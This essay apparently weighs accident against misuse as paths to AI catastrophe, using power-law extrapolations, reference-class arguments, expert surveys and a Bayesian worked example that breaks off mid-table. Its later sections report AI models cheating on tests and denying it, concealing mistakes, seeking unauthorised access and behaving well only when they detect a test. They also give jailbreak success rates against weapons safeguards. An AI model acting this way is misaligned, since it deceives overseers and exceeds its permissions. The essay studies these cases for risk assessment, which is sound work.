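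Extrapolating from smaller events to larger ones can work well when the difference in size is modest. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the data, drew random samples from the rest, and fitted a curve to the largest attacks in each sample. From these curves, they estimated an 11–35% probability of at least one attack the size of 11 September over the whole period. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) had already questioned the common view that the worst attacks are different in kind from ordinary ones. In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard suggested that the frequency of much smaller events may give accurate estimates for large ones.

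The attacks of September 2001 killed about six times as many people as the next largest event, so the curve had to reach only a little beyond the data. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended one much further, to biological attacks that could end humanity. Their estimate has four steps:

1. Earlier research put the exponent for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons at about 0.5.
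2. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000.
3. About one attack happens each year.
4. They assumed that 10% of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction.

The result is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an exponent of 0.41, gives 0.5 in a million.

Extrapolating this far makes the estimate very sensitive to the exponent. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the estimate by a factor of about nine, and reducing it to 0.4 raises the estimate by about the same factor. In Clauset and Woodard's data on all kinds of terrorism, the equivalent exponent is about 1.4, which would put the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people at about 1 in 38 trillion.

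The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents did. If the power law applies only to deadly attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate should be about 42 times lower. The estimate also mixes deaths with injuries. Its example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, in which nearly all the casualties survived. A power law also has no upper limit, so with an exponent of 0.5 it gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack kills 10 billion people, which is more than are alive today.

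Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their figures as rough guesses and expect the true risk to be higher, because past attacks don't reflect how much easier biotechnology could make future ones. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* reports that many leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1.0–3.3%, and calls these estimates somewhat too high. They are 60 to 200 times as large as the two power-law estimates, which add up to about 0.016% over the same period. The gap must come from beliefs about future technology, because history can't account for it.

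Freitas-Groff used the same power law for known extinction threats. Without the 10% step, and with 8 billion deaths instead of 5 billion, it gives a probability of 1 in 89,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. This is the highest estimate in the class and about ten times the class average, so the average depends heavily on this one extrapolation.

Freitas-Groff also tried fitting curves to deaths from AI, but doubted that the method suited the data. Few AI incidents had killed anyone, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. Both a normal (bell-shaped) curve and a log-normal one, which has a longer tail, put the yearly chance of an incident killing 8 billion people at practically zero. A power law put it between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600. The estimate therefore depended on the choice of curve, and there wasn't enough evidence in the data to tell which curve was right.

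Even a good fit would be informative only if the same process produced both small and large events, and most recorded AI incidents are not small versions of a catastrophe.

### Whether the outside view ends the argument

In the essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people name a reference class, read off its base rate, and then dismiss any argument about how AI works as the kind of inside-view thinking that experiments have discredited. He calls this a conversation-halter, a move that tries to stop a debate instead of answering the other side.

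Those experiments involved tasks such as homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. A student in this position would predict better by using the past result and ignoring the details of the new plan. Yudkowsky accepts this and explains that it works because there are many past cases, which resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Self-improving AI has no such set of past cases.

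When no past cases are clearly comparable, people can pick whichever reference class suits them, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One blogger grouped the prediction that AI will transform the world with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry, and concluded that after the next jump the economy could double every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would compare AI to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which little continued as before.

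Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years engaging with the arguments. He sees outside and inside views as ends of a scale. Outside views rely on features that have proved useful in many cases, while inside views rely on more theoretical ideas, such as "self-improvement", and on longer chains of inference. On this account, one can still listen to an argument while doubting it because similar arguments tend to be weak. Yudkowsky answered that people often look for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and that calling the result the outside view hides this.

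Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should start a discussion, not end it, but thinks rival classes are less of a problem than Yudkowsky suggests, because some are more plausible than others and the spread of their results gives a reasonable range. Listing the classes also shows what an extreme estimate depends on. Only the share of megafauna that humans wiped out gives a probability of extinction well above 50%, so a forecaster who bases such a figure on history has to defend that comparison.

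In the forum discussion, a commenter proposed the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared as a closer analogy than mammoths. Freitas-Groff found that of about 18 species in the genus, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of us. That would be a base rate of 5.6%, close to the average for the species class. The causes were too uncertain to add the figure, but the comparison still led Freitas-Groff to give more weight to the species class as a whole.

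Listing reference classes can also suggest causes to investigate. Humans wiped out an estimated 62–80% of megafauna in Australia and the Americas, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where large animals had lived alongside them for much longer. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI might improve too suddenly for people to adapt. The base rate then becomes part of an argument about how a catastrophe could happen, which is what Yudkowsky wanted people to discuss.

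These replies answer the charge of ending the argument too early, but they don't meet Yudkowsky's test of the barrel. Freitas-Groff's largest classes, such as car recalls, contain many similar cases but have little in common with AGI, while the classes closest to AGI contain only one or two cases. The study's range for extinction depends on which classes it includes and how it weights them. Adding failed prophecies of a new world would lower the bottom of the range, and giving the megafauna figure most of the weight would raise the top. The range is therefore better evidence of how widely reasonable people can disagree than of the true risk.

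### Priors that people don't state

Freitas-Groff's estimates are higher than the study's because they also account for other arguments. How much such arguments should change a person's estimate depends on what it was to begin with, and Garfinkel observes in a forum post on existential risks that people rarely state this. Some of those who worry most about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. They are in effect starting with a high estimate, perhaps near 50%, and looking for evidence to lower it. Others, including Garfinkel, start with a low estimate and expect to be given arguments for raising it.

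Suppose one person starts at 50% and another at 1%, and both accept that a new experiment's result is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first moves to 75% and the second to 2.9%. Each may think the other has misread the result, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. The second person would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 99 to reach 50%.

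The formulas for zero events contain the same hidden choice. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both start at 50% before any inventions are counted, so anyone who quotes their results of 7.1% or 3.8% has already sided with the first person.

Garfinkel adds that the starting point matters most for risks that are hard to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being real. For climate change, scientists can test models against past temperatures, so that estimate can change a lot. For misaligned AI, Garfinkel thinks the evidence consists largely of loose analogies and abstract arguments, so people's estimates stay close to where they began. People who study existential risk may therefore worry most about AI partly because it is the hardest risk to rule out. Garfinkel does not think this makes the worry irrational, since the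 same lack of clarity prevents anyone from being confident that the risk is small.

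## How experts and forecasters divide the risk

Records of laboratories, aircraft, AI incidents and extinct species give little guidance on how to divide the risk of an AI catastrophe among its causes, so researchers have also asked people who study the subject. The three most directly relevant studies are a 2021 survey of AI safety researchers and two larger studies from 2026. Their rankings of the causes differ, partly because they used different questions.

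### Six options in the 2021 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report answers from 75 researchers. They had contacted 135 people in August 2020, most of them at leading organisations for AI safety and governance. Respondents were to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book of that name.
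- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- People fight a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI.
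- One or more people intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The answers are therefore conditional shares. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die), and the median rating was 2.

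The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, which makes them accidents in the broad sense. The median respondent gave them a combined 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. This can happen when respondents agree that misalignment is likely but disagree about the form it would take. Suppose three researchers each give 60% to a different misalignment scenario and 5% to each of the other two. The median for each scenario is 5%, but the median for all three combined is 70%.

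The means, which are easier to add than the medians, were between 15% and 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". Together, the three misalignment scenarios had roughly 45–54% of the total, and war and misuse had roughly 30–36%. These sums are approximate because Clarke and colleagues asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have found the scenario as plausible as before but come to think that another catastrophe was more likely to happen first, which would also lower the scenario's share.

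### What an even split would give

Someone who knew nothing about AI and divided 100% evenly among six options would give each one 16.7%, close to the means for the five named scenarios. They would also give the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total, exactly the median. The result could therefore reflect what researchers believe about AI, or partly reflect the list of options, which had three forms of misalignment and only one of misuse.

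Psychologists have shown that such lists affect people's answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate how often various problems stop a car from starting. One group saw six named causes plus "all other problems", and gave that last category 7.8%. Another group saw a list that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had given those three causes 39%, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing causes. In another experiment, people gave a cause a larger total share when the researchers split it into two.

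Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied this second effect, called unpacking, in *Support Theory*. Students judged on average that 58% of deaths were due to natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. Naming the parts of a category reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook and makes those cases more vivid.

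Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, use the term partition dependence for the way probabilities depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every listed option an equal share and then adjust too little. A simple formula captures the idea:

answer = w × even share + (1 − w) × belief

Here w is the strength of the pull towards an even split. Suppose a researcher believes misalignment would cause 30% of AI catastrophes, and w is 0.5. If misalignment makes up three of six options, an even split gives it 50% and the researcher answers 40%. If it is one of four options, alongside war, misuse and "other", an even split gives it 25% and the same researcher answers 27.5%.

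The main reply is that individual respondents to the 2021 survey did not divide the risk evenly. Clarke and colleagues found that 96% of them gave at least one option 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Each named scenario also received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option. That average would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option. The averages are therefore similar largely because strong opinions cancel out.

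This shows that most researchers did not simply split their answers evenly, but they may still have been pulled partway towards doing so. The researcher in the example moves halfway towards an even split and can still give very uneven answers. Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The low confidence of the survey's respondents suggests that knowledge of AI safety may not have protected them much. The strength of the pull is unknown because everyone saw the same list. Showing different lists to random halves of the sample would have measured it.

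### Catastrophes outside the list

"Other" had the highest median of the six options, at 20%. Even that may be too low if the experiment with car faults is a guide, because people tend to give too little probability to causes that a list doesn't name. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, also puts a catch-all first. It describes several overlapping kinds of bad outcome: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over misaligned AI, a few people taking power, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian states. The researcher guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely outcome is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause.

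The essay rates an AI takeover lower partly because present models fail in ways related to their task. They may follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, or break an obvious rule to finish. They don't generally pretend to do one task while pursuing an unrelated goal. The researcher calls this "bounded misalignment" and accepts that it could still do great harm in high-stakes uses, and that scheming may appear in more capable systems.

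The survey's catch-all, "other", was for scenarios missing from the list, while the essay's, a "hot mess", can include several listed scenarios at once. A respondent in 2020 who expected a mixture of cyberattacks, misaligned systems and political breakdown might have assigned it to whichever part seemed largest. Such a mixture would also be hard to classify as accident or misuse, because nobody would have wanted the final result but many of the harms that led to it would have been deliberate.

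The survey defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if someone had built it in time. It is unclear how many respondents read the question that way, but those who did had a reason to assign a larger share of the risk to war or to "other".

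### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran one on AI risk between September and November 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed the 24 subject categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced the results in June.

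For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or other harm the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts went by the most severe.

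They answered for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks, while under pragmatic mitigation they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity, and for misalignment.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigation |
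|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order of the leading risks is uncertain because the interval for weapons and cyberattacks contains every other estimate in the table except the one for false information. Mitigation lowers the estimates for deliberate attacks and misalignment by 8 or 9 percentage points each, so it barely changes how the two compare.

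Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each row reflects a different group: 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 in environmental harm. They gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic with mitigation, compared with 9% for misalignment. This could mean that environmental harm is the greater danger, or only that the people who study it are more pessimistic. People who specialise in a risk may have chosen it because it worried them.

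The order was different when all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question, but twentieth by severity.

Losses could also meet the financial threshold for "catastrophic" without a disaster in the ordinary sense. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At $25 billion a year, such losses would pass $100 billion in just over four years, even if no single crime was especially large. It is unclear from the question whether experts should add up losses over the whole period. If some did, their estimates partly reflect ordinary fraud continuing.

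### Counting the same disaster several times

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Doing so would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18).

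At the other extreme, every catastrophe in the other categories might also count as a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be only 21.5%. The published averages are compatible with any figure from 21.5% to near certainty.

Suppose a company rushing to beat a rival releases a model before testing is finished, and a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen that kills two million people. The disaster fits under three categories: competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If it had a 10% chance of happening and nothing else could go wrong, an expert could correctly give each category 10%. The total risk would still be 10%, but adding the three figures would give 30%, and treating them as independent would give 27%.

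Competitive dynamics overlaps with other categories almost by definition. Peter Slattery of the research team called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly treat structure as a perspective on all risks, but the study lists competition separately, beside the harms it helps to cause.

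Dangerous capabilities causes more trouble for a comparison of accident and misuse. The category covers mass harm from malicious people, from misaligned systems and from technical failure, so its 21.5% doesn't belong to any one path. How one assigns it can decide which path leads:

| Assumption about dangerous capabilities | Misuse | Misalignment and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 21% | 17% |
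| All malicious, with no overlap | 42.5% | 17% |
| All accidental, with no overlap | 21% | 38.5% |

The last two rows are extremes, calculated as if the categories didn't overlap to keep the arithmetic simple. Even the first row is an imperfect comparison, because it leaves out misuse through fraud and political manipulation, as well as accidents from unreliable systems or from several AI systems interacting badly.

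Overlap affected the 2021 survey differently. Its respondents divided the probability of a single catastrophe among the options, so an unclear case could shift probability between options but not add to the total. When a reader tried in the comments to use the survey to compare the importance of work on alignment and on cooperation, Clarke replied that the scenarios overlapped and that better cooperation could make both war and misalignment less likely. The reader thought the three misalignment scenarios overlapped little with war and misuse. If so, the 50% for misalignment as a group is more reliable than the figures for its three parts.

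### The 2026 forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The 62% is a probability, not the share of experts who expect such an event.

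If an AI catastrophe does happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. The causes they named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They named transport accidents and people deliberately weaponising AI less often still.

Cyberattacks are usually deliberate, so the low rank of deliberate weaponisation doesn't show that forecasters expect accidents to dominate. Suppose, using invented figures that fit the published order, that the shares were 30% each for infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, 18% for military systems, and 11% each for transport accidents and weaponisation. If every cyberattack is misuse, accidents (infrastructure and transport) and misuse (cyberattacks and weaponisation) total 41% each. Which path led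 would then depend on the military cases, which are among the hardest to classify. Some cyberattacks could also be accidents, like the break-ins that AI models carried out during safety tests without their developers intending them.

The panel's answers are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study's. Multiplying the panel's medians of 62% and 25% gives roughly a 15% chance of a harmful event by 2031, though medians don't strictly multiply. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. An event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so consistent forecasters would give the lower threshold at least as high a probability.

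The two groups may disagree, but they also answered different questions. The Delphi threshold includes harms to democracy, rights and privacy, and possibly losses that build up over years, while the panel considered a single event. Much of the Delphi study's probability of catastrophe may therefore come from outcomes with few deaths.

### AI's share of global catastrophe

The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger disaster, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI. Forecasters considered two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these figures:

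| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. These shares compare AI with other dangers, such as natural pandemics, but don't separate AI accidents from misuse.

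Some forecasters gave AI a high share of the risk because they expected it to play a part in almost everything, which made a catastrophe without AI hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial. A reader commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) raised a related doubt about the Delphi study, asking how much its probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might be associated with the risks only because people now use it everywhere, and not because it had increased them.

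The Delphi study can't show whether AI adds to the total risk, since its experts considered only AI. The panel's figures suggest that its experts think it does. With rapid progress, the median chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. AI's risk was 10%, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI's risk was 2% and its share of the total was 30%, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5%. If the experts were only reassigning risk from other dangers to AI, the remainder should shrink as AI's share grows. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

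### The 2022 tournament and AI progress

The 2022 forecasting tournament largely treated AI as a single cause. Its AI specialists gave AI a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction, about six and eight times the superforecasters' estimates, respectively. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

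Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. The specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

This record is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't measure how wrong they were. A person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control. The error matters most when an estimate depends on the speed of progress. In the 2026 panel, experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so a forecaster who underestimates progress will give the higher figure too little weight.

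It is less clear how faster progress would change the shares of risk from accidents and misuse. Faster progress leaves developers less time to find faults in their systems and gives attackers better tools before defences are ready. Neither the tournament nor the panel's published results include separate forecasts for the two paths under slow and rapid progress.

### Accident and misuse across the studies

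The table sets out the nearest thing to a comparison of accident and misuse in each study.

| Study | Harm | Period | Closest to accident | Closest to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 survey | Existential catastrophe, assumed to have happened | No deadline | Three misalignment scenarios: median 50% | Misuse and war: medians of 10–12.5% each |
| MIT Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | To 2030 | Misalignment: about 17% | Weapons and cyberattacks: 21% |
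| LEAP | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To 2050 | Infrastructure errors: top tier | Cyberattacks: top tier; deliberate weaponisation: lower tier |

None of the three groups' results supports treating either accident or misuse as negligible. Their agreement is some evidence that both risks matter, although the groups draw on overlapping communities and have read many of the same arguments.

Misalignment has a clear lead only in the 2021 survey, which had the highest threshold. This fits the argument that very few people want an existential catastrophe. But that survey was also the one with three misalignment scenarios on its list, which could have contributed to the lead. Without a version of the survey that changed only the threshold or only the list, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

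War widens the uncertainty further. Clarke and colleagues described it as a scenario in which people's deliberate actions directly cause the catastrophe. If all such wars count as misuse, the mean answers from 75 people, leaving out "other", make misalignment about 1.5 times as likely as misuse. But leaders may start a war deliberately without intending an existential catastrophe. If all the wars count as accidents for that reason, the same answers make accidents about four times as likely as misuse.

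A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking how likely an AI catastrophe that meets a fixed threshold is, and then in what share of such catastrophes someone wanted harm on that scale. It could ask separately how much competition had contributed, so that structural causes would not take a share of the 100% divided between accident and misuse. Respondents would then have to apply one definition of accident and misuse to every case, including the wars.

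## Weighing the paths against each other

The surveys put accident and misuse close together, and their rankings depended partly on how each question divided up the risk. A forecaster can avoid some of that trouble by estimating the two paths separately, with the same threshold and period for both:

1. Fix one threshold, one period and one rule for sorting cases.
2. Take a range of priors for each path from several reference classes.
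3. Multiply the odds of each path by the Bayes factors of the evidence about it.
4. Repeat the calculation with other priors from the range and see whether the ranking changes.

In the following example, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least a million people, and the period is the ten years from 2027 to 2036. A catastrophe counts as misuse if someone wanted harm on that scale, and otherwise as an accident, so each one belongs to exactly one path. Competition can contribute to either path and isn't counted as a separate one. The probabilities and Bayes factors are illustrative.

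### Starting figures

No industrial or laboratory accident since 1945 is known to have killed a million people, although a laboratory origin for COVID-19 remains possible. If we treat the eight decades since then as eight trials without such an accident, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.5/9, or 5.6%, that one will happen in the next decade. The prior that starts at 1% gives 0.01/9, or 0.1%. Both figures cover accidents with any technology, so the probability for AI alone could be lower, but it could also be higher because AI may be more dangerous than the technologies in the record.

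For misuse, a forecaster can use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for chemical and biological terrorism. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance that an attack kills at least a million people is 1,000,000^(−0.5), or 1 in 1,000. At one attack a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is about 1%. If the law holds only for deadly attacks, that chance is 42 times lower, or about 0.02%. Including attacks by governments would raise the estimate, but the forecaster would then have to guess how often AI would be the means of attack.

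The base rates from these classes differ by a factor of 40 or 50 for each path. The example starts with a 2% probability for each path and later varies it between 0.2% and 6%, a somewhat narrower range.

Developers have a closer reference class in their own earlier models. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists "prior expectations" as a separate line of evidence on whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might sabotage its work. These expectations come from experience with previous models and from the incentives in training. However, all of those earlier models were weaker than the systems that people worry about most.

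A prior must not already include the evidence used to update it. For example, the forecasts from the May and June 2026 panel would be a poor prior for updating on tests from 2025, because the panel's members could already have taken those tests into account.

### Misaligned behaviour in tests

Many alarming test results would be almost as likely if no accident were coming, so they deserve Bayes factors close to 1.

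*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. All five of the highly capable models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. But cheating is unsurprising even if the long-term risk is low, because training rewards high scores and a shortcut can earn one. If there were a 95% chance of seeing such results before an accidental catastrophe and an 80% chance of seeing them if none were coming, the Bayes factor would be about 1.2.

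Behaviour that crosses a boundary deserves more weight. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by the same institute. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, sought unauthorised access, put files on the public internet and communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. Such cases could also occur in a low-risk world, but they are closer to the failures that would matter in a catastrophe, so a factor of 2 seems reasonable.

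There are two reasons not to go much higher. First, all six cases came from unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*), and a company with a working safety process should find faults before release. Second, no model in these cases came near to killing anyone. However, the earliest incident happened in October 2025, nearly a year before the disclosure, so outsiders learn of such failures late and don't know how many go unnoticed.

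The six cases are probably nearer to one piece of evidence than to six, because they came from one company and failures of this kind tend to occur together. It would therefore be a mistake to give each case its own factor. Six independent factors of 1.5 would multiply the odds by about 11 and raise a 2% prior to 19%. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that a single general factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation, so models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. The paper acknowledges that this pattern may not be stable with so few models.

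### Why a clean test may mean little

However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Alignment may have improved, or the models may only have become better at noticing tests.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows how much the difference matters. In its simple case, the odds that a system is misaligned start out even, and a misaligned system misbehaves on 1% of inputs, independently each time. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the odds of misalignment fall to 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

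The calculation assumes that the system can't adapt to being tested. If half of all misaligned systems recognised every test and behaved well in it, they would always pass, and the odds of misalignment would fall only from 1:1 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. Further tests of the same kind would barely lower that probability. Anthropic judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the company's evidence, but this judgement has to be made again for each stronger model. A factor of 0.8 represents the drop in cheating as mildly reassuring.

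### Developers' reports of malicious use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it. In another, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

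The existence of such cases, like that of fraud in the incident databases, is almost no evidence of a coming catastrophe, so a factor of 1.1 is enough. The number of cases also doesn't measure how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones.

The change in who can carry out an attack is more informative. Anthropic found single operators sustaining campaigns against many victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In the model of developers and attackers, this raises the number of people who could attempt something serious and their chance of success. But the attackers wanted money or secrets, people still chose the targets, and breaking into mailboxes is very different from killing a million people. A factor of 1.3 allows for some transfer of skill from small attacks to large ones.

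Anthropic's biological cases involve a more relevant kind of harm but are harder to interpret. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Scientists with no wish to hurt anyone also propose such research, so the request is weak evidence of malice. If the research went ahead and the virus escaped, that would be an accident.

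### Tests of safeguards and dangerous knowledge

Evaluations of weapons risk measure both whether a model has enough knowledge to help and whether its safeguards stop it from helping. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced groups to produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the overall risk from such weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

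According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer, and that they gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons in November 2026 succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success with the first model and a 51% chance with the second. In practice, a developer may notice the attempts and close the account, and a chatbot's answer is only one step towards a weapon.

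Gray Swan also found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, while attacks on its biological safeguards succeeded 6.2% of the time. The higher cheating rate doesn't show that accidents are a greater risk than misuse, because the attack rate was measured only among deliberate attempts to cause a failure. Neither rate accounts for how often such tasks or attacks occur, or how much harm follows.

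Such safeguard failures would probably occur even if the risk were low, since no filter is perfect and most people who get past one could not build a weapon. The results should therefore raise the odds that the risk is high by a factor of about 1.1.

### The calculation and its sensitivity

Developers' views of their own controls are evidence about both paths. Constantin quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The admission is commercially awkward and the incidents support it, though a careful company might write this even if the danger were small. Its factor in the table is 1.5 for accidents. For misuse it is 1.2, because poor security also helps thieves.

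| Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Accident | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Models cheat in tests | 1.2 | 1 |
| Models conceal errors and cross boundaries | 2 | 1 |
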